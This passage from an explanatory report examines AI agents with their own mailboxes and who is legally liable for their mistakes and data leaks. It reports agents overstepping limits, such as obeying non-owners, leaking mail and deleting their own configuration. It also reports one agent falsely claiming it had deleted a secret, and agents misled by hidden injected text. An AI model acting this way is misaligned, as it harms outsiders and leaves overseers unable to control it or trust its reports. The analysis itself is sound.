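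Two agents can keep such an exchange going for a long time. Shapira and colleagues told two of theirs to respond to each other on Discord with a thought and another question. According to their paper, the exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. According to the study's website, *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, 2026), it lasted about an hour, so the duration is uncertain. According to both, the agents kept talking because a person who owned neither of them had asked them to. Mail systems have long had safeguards against automatic replies that answer each other, but an agent's replies are different every time and look like normal correspondence.

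Agents can also send emails faster than people want to read them. AI Weirdness' *It's 11:00 pm. Do you know where your AI agent is?* describes one agent sending the writer six emails in a minute. Sending them takes almost no effort, but the recipient still has to work out whether any of them matters.

### Who the recipient thinks is writing

The email Pike received gave the Claude model's name as the sender and had a notice at the bottom that he was dealing with an AI system. The message was still unwelcome, but he could tell that no person had written it.

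When an agent works through a person's account, recipients have fewer clues that an AI wrote the message. In *Laying it on thick*, Sloan (2026) complained about a sharp increase in personalised promotional emails that people had apparently told an AI to write and send from their own accounts. He considered the emails dishonest because they faked a personal interest in the recipient's work. A separate address for the agent would make that interest harder to fake.

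But the address may not be enough to tell recipients that they are writing to an AI. Many mail applications show only the sender's name until the reader taps it. Someone who does see agents.company.com may take it for a department of human agents, especially if the company sells travel or insurance. If the coworker agent is called "Events Team", the Lisbon venue might think it is writing to Ana's colleagues and include something it would tell only a person. None of these projects measured how often recipients mistook an agent for a person. Putting "AI agent" in the sender's name would be a simple precaution, whether or not the law requires disclosure.

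### Mistakes under the company's name

An agent's mistaken email can pass SPF, DKIM and DMARC because it did come from the company's domain. The recipient then has good reason to treat it as an official message from the company. For example, if the events agent cancels the wrong hotel booking, the hotel has good reason to treat the cancellation as genuine.

In an experiment that Willison (2026) discussed in May, an AI agent placed orders with suppliers. When it made a mistake, it often sent them several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY" to change or cancel the orders. It also sent the police a diagram, which they returned for revision. Willison considered this worse than an unwanted thank-you note because outsiders had to work to correct the agent's errors. He argued that experimenters should have a person review any outgoing action that affects other people.

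The name on the message also affects who gets the blame. Willison saw people criticise Anthropic for the email to Pike because it carried the name of Anthropic's model, although Anthropic had nothing to do with the experiment. People who get mail from a coworker agent will more reasonably blame the company whose domain is in the address.

They can also block that domain. Google gives agents a separate subdomain, so a recipient can block agents.company.com and still accept mail from employees at company.com. Mail providers judge senders partly by how often people report their messages as spam and how often they write to addresses that don't exist. So an agent that invents addresses, as those in AI Village did, could make it harder for the company's other agents to deliver mail.

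### How a managed account would differ

Neither project used Google's coworker agent, and some of the differences are large.

| | Laboratory agents | AI Village | Gemini coworker agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Proton | Google Workspace | Google Workspace |
| Other access | Commands on the agent's own machine, and its own instructions | A computer with open internet access | Files shared with it and systems the company connects |
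| Models | Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 | Models from several companies | Gemini, or Claude if the customer chooses it |
| Who directs it | Owners, and researchers looking for failures | Organisers who set broad goals | Colleagues, and possibly outsiders |

The worst damage in the laboratory depended on unusually loose permissions. A coworker agent whose administrator controls its settings shouldn't be able to delete its own configuration when someone in a chat asks it to. The email leaks are more relevant, because the agent only had to read its mail and reply, as most coworker agents will have to do.

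It is less certain that the difference in models matters. Better models have appeared since both projects and may judge such requests more sensibly, but Doug and Mira used a capable model and still ran commands for someone who wasn't their owner. The researchers didn't put every agent through the same tests, so their cases are a poor basis for comparing Kimi with Claude.

People looking for failures will find more of them in two weeks than ordinary colleagues would, because most colleagues are honest and want the agent to work. But a company's agent may run for years and deal with far more people than the laboratory agents did, and one person asking for somebody else's mail could be enough to cause a failure. Nobody in AI Village was looking for weaknesses, so its unwanted emails are better evidence of what an agent may do when its instructions are too broad.

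### What companies have reported

There is very little evidence from companies that have given agents mailboxes for ordinary work, though it would be the most useful kind. As of early December 2026, no preview customer appeared to have published a detailed account of how its Gemini coworker agent handled email. Google lists the companies that tested the product early, but not their results.

Customer statements on a vendor's pages have a related weakness, because the vendor chooses which ones to publish. The Best Buy employee Google quoted was unusually frank about neglected service accounts, but Google's product was supposed to solve that problem. His statement is good evidence that the problem exists but weak evidence that the product solves it, and it doesn't concern an agent with a mailbox.

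Microsoft's customers have had longer to try a similar design. In November 2025, Microsoft (2025) told administrators that they would soon be able to create "Agentic Users", which would work through email, Teams and meetings. Microsoft also promised higher productivity, but this was a sales prediction made before the general rollout.

Microsoft then made Agent 365 generally available on 1 May 2026 (Microsoft, 2026), but 365 Community's *Microsoft Agent 365 FAQ*, an unofficial guide to the launch, listed the mode in which an agent sends email from its own mailbox as still in preview. Microsoft's documentation distinguishes agents that act for a user, agents that act as an application and agents with their own user identity. A customer who praises or criticises Agent 365 may therefore be describing an agent that uses an employee's account rather than one with its own mailbox.

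An independent report on a single agent could answer many of the open questions. It would give how many emails the agent sent to and received from outsiders, how many of its messages contained errors, and how many a person had checked first. It should also include complaints from recipients. A company that counts only the hours its employees saved would miss the time its suppliers spent dealing with the agent's mistakes.

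## Who is legally responsible for what the agent does

If a coworker agent cancels the wrong hotel booking, the hotel can't sue the agent. The agent has an email address and an entry in the company directory, but it isn't a *legal person*, meaning someone or something that can own property, make contracts and be sued. People are legal persons, and legislation gives companies a similar standing. Creating a Workspace account for software doesn't give it that standing.

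The word "agent" adds to the confusion because in law it means a person who acts for somebody else and can commit them to a contract. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential American summary of this law, treats a computer program as only an instrument of whoever uses it, not as an agent in that sense. The UK Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, took a similar position in January 2026. Its *Data protection and privacy risks* states that an AI agent has no legal standing of its own, and that a company is still responsible for how it uses personal data even if it blames an agent for a mistake.

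Anyone with a complaint has to trace the agent's act to a company or an individual. How they do that depends on whether the complaint is about a contract, a false statement or the misuse of personal data.

### When the agent's email makes a contract

Suppose the Lisbon venue offers its main hall for €9,000 and the events agent replies that the company accepts. In the United States, the main rules for this case are in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a guide from the law firm Proskauer. UETA uses the term *electronic agent* for a program that starts an action or answers a message without a person reviewing it.

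Section 14, Minnesota's version of which is the Revisor of Statutes' *325L.14 Automated Transactions*, allows two electronic agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. It also allows an electronic agent and a person to form one. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that today's AI agents can probably bind their users this way. In New York, the federal E-SIGN Act has a similar effect. It stops a court from rejecting a contract only because an electronic agent helped to form it, provided that the agent's action is legally attributable to the party to be bound.

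Under Section 14 of UETA, a contract can be formed even if no human agreed to it. Ordinary contract law still governs the terms, so a court would still have to decide whether the agent's reply was a definite acceptance or just part of a negotiation. The venue would also have to show that the email was the company's act. UETA allows any form of proof, and a valid DKIM signature from agents.company.com would be good evidence.

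The outcome is less certain if the company had told the agent never to spend more than €5,000. With a human employee, a court would look for *apparent authority*, which binds the company if its own conduct led the venue to reasonably believe that the employee could make the deal. The doctrine concerns legal persons, so it doesn't fit software exactly, but a court could reason similarly. The company gave the agent an address on its own domain and the job of arranging events, and the venue couldn't see the spending limit. A company can reduce this risk by stating in every message the agent sends to suppliers that no booking is final until a named person confirms it.

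If someone at the venue mistypes a figure while dealing with the agent, section 10 of UETA may let them undo the result, provided the agent gave them no chance to correct the error and they act promptly. The section protects individuals who make errors when dealing with somebody else's program, but not a company whose own program makes the error.

That company would have to rely on the general law of mistake, which courts have rarely applied to software. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a trading program had sold one cryptocurrency for another at about 250 times the market rate after a fault on an exchange. The exchange reversed the trades, and Singapore's Court of Appeal held that the exchange had broken its contract by doing so. To decide whether the seller had knowingly exploited a mistake, the majority looked at what its programmer knew and had in mind when he wrote the program. That test suits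 software that follows fixed instructions much better than a language model that offers a price nobody wrote down. UETA's official comments acknowledge that courts may have to adapt the rules if programs become able to act autonomously.

The United Nations' trade law commission proposed a more suitable rule in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting. Under this rule, the other party can't rely on an automated system's action if the company couldn't reasonably have expected that action and the other party knew this or should have known. A venue that asked for €9,000 and received an acceptance at €90,000 couldn't keep the difference, and a criminal couldn't enforce a deal he obtained through hidden text. A caterer who had no reason to suspect anything might still be able to enforce an order for 800 lunches that a third party had tricked the agent into placing. The model law has no force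 until a country adopts it. The Lisbon booking may also come under Portuguese law, in which case UETA wouldn't apply.

### The airline that blamed its chatbot

A company can be liable for its software's false statement even if the statement didn't create a contract. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided in February 2024. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. Its answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which didn't allow claims after the trip. Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

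Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission." It held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Air Canada had to pay Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

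Moffatt won on *negligent misrepresentation*, which means that someone carelessly made a false statement and another person lost money by reasonably relying on it. The same reasoning could apply if the events agent wrongly told a guest that the company would refund a train ticket. Publishing the correct policy elsewhere might not be enough. Air Canada had done that, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another.

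The decision has limited legal weight. The tribunal handles small claims, other courts don't have to follow its decisions, and Air Canada offered little evidence about how the chatbot worked. Moffatt was also a consumer relying on an official source of information. A hotel chain that knew it was negotiating with experimental software might find it harder to show that relying on it was reasonable.

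In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California ruled in July 2024 that a job applicant could continue a discrimination claim against Workday, whose software screened applicants for employers. The court accepted that Workday itself could count as the employers' agent, because they had given it work that their own staff would traditionally do. The ruling was preliminary, but it suggests that a company that supplies an AI system can't always leave responsibility to its customers.

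Patel's *AI agents are starting to act inside the transaction* describes a March 2026 preliminary injunction in Amazon's case against the AI company Perplexity. The court found that Perplexity's shopping agent may have broken federal law. The dispute was not about whether the agent's purchases would bind the customer. No appeal court appears to have ruled on whether a company must honour an email that a language model wrote and sent without review.

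### What the UK regulator asked

On 8 October 2026, the day Google announced the Gemini agent, the ICO opened a call for evidence on AI agents. It had also asked OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about reports of agents getting round protections, according to *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026). Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance."

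The ICO's call for evidence closed on 20 November. It created no new duties, but the responses will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which the ICO will take into account when it enforces the law. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, describes a 37-page document that sets out the ICO's existing expectations in a section for each of six themes. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, counted 30 requests for evidence. Eight of them concern transparency, more than any other theme.

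Several of the requests bear directly on a coworker agent:

- **Roles.** The ICO asked what an agent's developer should tell the companies that use it, so that everyone can work out who is legally in charge of the personal data.
- **Logs.** It asked about structured logs that record an agent's identity alongside its actions, in a form that reveals tampering. It also asked about summaries and audit trails that show whose data an agent used.
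- **Agent identifiers.** It asked about identifiers with six parts, which could carry far more information than an email address.
- **Separate sessions.** It asked how companies keep one user's data away from another's.

Google could answer the request about an agent's identity more easily than the one about whose data the agent used, because the published log fields identify accounts, messages and files but not the guests named in them. The question about sessions is hard to apply to an agent that has one memory shared by its whole team.

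Heaton (2026), in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*, turns the themes into questions for a small business. These include whether instructions in an email or web page could make the agent send information to the wrong place, and whether the business has written down who is responsible for the agent's errors.

A week before the call closed, the ICO published *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on AI in online advertising. It mainly found that AI agents create no new set of data protection requirements there, although they can change how companies need to apply the existing ones. The ICO also wrote that companies need evidence of how a supplier handles data and shouldn't rely on labels or contractual assurances alone. The report is about advertising, but the same reasoning would count against a company whose only evidence about its coworker agent was Google's launch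 post. The statutory code was still in preparation.

### Strangers' personal data in the mailbox

The two main roles in European and British data protection law are the *controller*, which decides why and how to use personal data, and the *processor*, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. Controllers that make those decisions together are joint controllers. The ICO's *Generative AI fifth call for evidence* explains that joint controllers must agree who is responsible for what, though their shares need not be equal.

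Ana's company would normally be the controller of the events agent's mailbox, because it decided to have an agent and chose its job. Google would normally be the processor. If Google used the messages for its own purposes, it would become a controller for that use. When a job goes to Claude, Anthropic's role depends on where the model runs. If Google runs it without giving Anthropic access, Anthropic may have no role at all. If the text reaches Anthropic, Anthropic is probably a further processor, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires the controller's authorisation for that. A company should therefore check its contract before anyone selects the model.

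The mailbox will contain data about people who never chose to deal with an AI system. The venue might forward a list of its staff, or a guest might explain that her husband is ill. Under the GDPR, the company has to tell people how it uses their data even if it got the data from somebody else, generally within a month. There are exceptions, for instance where telling them would take disproportionate effort. The privacy notice on the company's website should at least mention the agent.

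The company also has to limit what the agent keeps. The ICO advises against giving an agent access to information just because it might be useful in the future, and compares this to the principle of least privilege. By that standard, the company should have a better reason for keeping last year's guest lists in the agent's mailbox than that the agent might need them.

Companies need an additional legal ground to use some of this data, known as *special category data*. A request for kosher or halal food can reveal a guest's religion, and an allergy is information about health. An agent can also infer such data. If someone asks the events agent to arrange seating that will suit everyone, it might, without being asked, work out guests' religions from their menus and record them in its memory.

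If a guest asks the company to give her a copy of her data or delete it, somebody has to search the mailbox, the agent's Drive storage, its memory and any stored prompts. The company can't rely on the agent's report that it has finished, because the laboratory agent falsely reported deleting a secret. The company also has to correct false data. The ICO warns that a wrong fact in an agent's memory could affect many later decisions, and that agents can pass inaccurate information to each other.

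If the attendee list goes to the wrong recipient, the company generally has 72 hours after becoming aware of the leak to notify the data protection authority, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to the guests is high, the company must tell them too. A processor that discovers the leak first must inform the controller without undue delay. This duty matters for an agent on Google's servers because Google may see signs of a problem that its customer can't.

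A company that expects a system to pose a high risk to people must assess that risk before it starts using the system. An agent that can read strangers' mail, remember it and reply without review probably needs such an assessment, which the company could also use to decide whether the agent needs an open mailbox.

### Telling people that they are writing to an AI

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, to move the dates for high-risk systems and for machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, but it didn't propose moving the date for this duty. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover,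 whichever is higher for a large company.

Google is the provider of the Gemini agent, so the duty to build in the disclosure falls mainly on Google, even though Ana's company chooses the agent's name. A company that had its own agent developed and put it into service under its own brand could become the provider. The duty covers the Lisbon venue's staff, who are people in the EU. If another AI agent runs the venue's mailbox, there may be nobody to inform until a person joins the exchange.

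The EU AI Act does not require providers to disclose the use of AI where it would be obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person. Google could argue that an address at agents.company.com makes it obvious, but the argument is weak because a recipient may never see the address or may think "agents" means human staff. Where disclosure is required, it must be clear and distinguishable and come no later than the first interaction. A subdomain alone would probably not meet that standard.

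A sender name such as "Events assistant (AI)", together with a sentence at the top of the first email, very likely would. A notice at the bottom, like the one Rob Pike received, is more open to dispute, since a person may reply before reading that far. The agent should also identify itself when it joins a conversation Ana began, because the venue's staff will otherwise assume she is still writing.

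California has a narrower rule, in force since 2019, that bans using a bot to deceive someone about its artificial identity in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. The rule requires intent to mislead, so a company that merely gave its agent a vague name would probably not have broken it.

### Who pays for the Lisbon leak

The guests whose phone numbers leaked will usually complain to Ana's company, since it is the controller and they know its name. The ICO holds organisations responsible for the agents they "develop, deploy or integrate." Who ultimately bears the cost depends on what caused the leak.

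| Cause of the leak | Who answers to the guests | Who may bear the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ana told the agent to send the whole list | The company | The company, which may discipline Ana |
| A colleague gave the agent access it didn't need | The company | The company |
| Hidden text misled the agent | The company, unless it can prove that it was in no way responsible | The company, the criminal if anyone finds them, or Google if it broke a duty of its own |
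| A fault in Google's system exposed the mailbox | Google, and the company unless it can prove that it was in no way responsible | Google, up to any limit in its contract with the company |

Under the GDPR, a processor is liable to the guests only if it broke the rules for processors or ignored the controller's lawful instructions. If both companies are liable for the same harm, a guest can claim the full amount from either one, and the companies then divide the cost. Cloud contracts commonly cap what the provider owes its customer, often at a year's fees, but the cap doesn't reduce what the guests can claim. Providers also tend to promise less for preview products than for finished ones.

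New EU rules on defective products cover software and apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. They are unlikely to help much here because they compensate individuals for injury, damage to property and the destruction or corruption of personal files. They don't cover a company's lost booking fee, and they probably don't cover a leaked phone number.

Ana is unlikely to owe the guests anything for an honest mistake, because employers are generally liable for what their staff do in the course of their work. An employer may not be liable for a deliberate leak, however. In *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020), the UK Supreme Court held that a supermarket wasn't vicariously liable for an employee who published colleagues' payroll data because of a personal grudge. An employee who used the events agent to take revenge on the company could be in a similar position,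 and having the agent's name on the email wouldn't protect them.

The named owner has a mostly internal role and is supposed to review the agent's access, answer complaints and stop the agent when necessary. Being listed in a directory as the owner doesn't normally make that person liable to outsiders or relieve the company of its duties.

### Whether a separate identity clarifies blame

Nadella argues that every agent should have its own identity, partly for accountability, and he has a good case. Logging the agent's actions under its own name keeps investigators from blaming Ana for an email that software sent, and the guests can complain to whoever owns that software.

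The opposing view is that a separate name lets people blame the agent. Air Canada tried to blame a chatbot that had no mailbox or directory entry. A coworker agent looks far more like a colleague, so "the events agent decided" will sound natural in a meeting, even though one person chose its task and another approved its permissions. Ana also has less reason to check a message that won't carry her name.

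Experiments give this worry some support. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis et al., 2025), people reported die rolls for money. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but only 12% to 16% were honest when they could give a machine a general goal, somewhere between maximum accuracy and maximum profit. Participants didn't have to tell the machine to lie, which may have made cheating easier. An office worker who asks an agent to "get the venue to lower its price" is in a similar position. But the study didn't test whether giving the agent a separate account makes a difference, and Ana might be just as tempted when using an assistant in her own account.

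Blame can also fall on someone who had little control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the human operator nearest to an automated system may take the blame for its failure, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. A named owner who can't see the agent's prompts, change its permissions or switch it off could easily be blamed in the same way.

To guard against both problems, a company can record who asked for each job and who approved the agent's access, and do so before something goes wrong and gives people a reason to deny their part. The owner also needs the power to restrict the agent and enough time to review its work. A manager named as the owner of 40 agents is unlikely to know what any of them promised a supplier.
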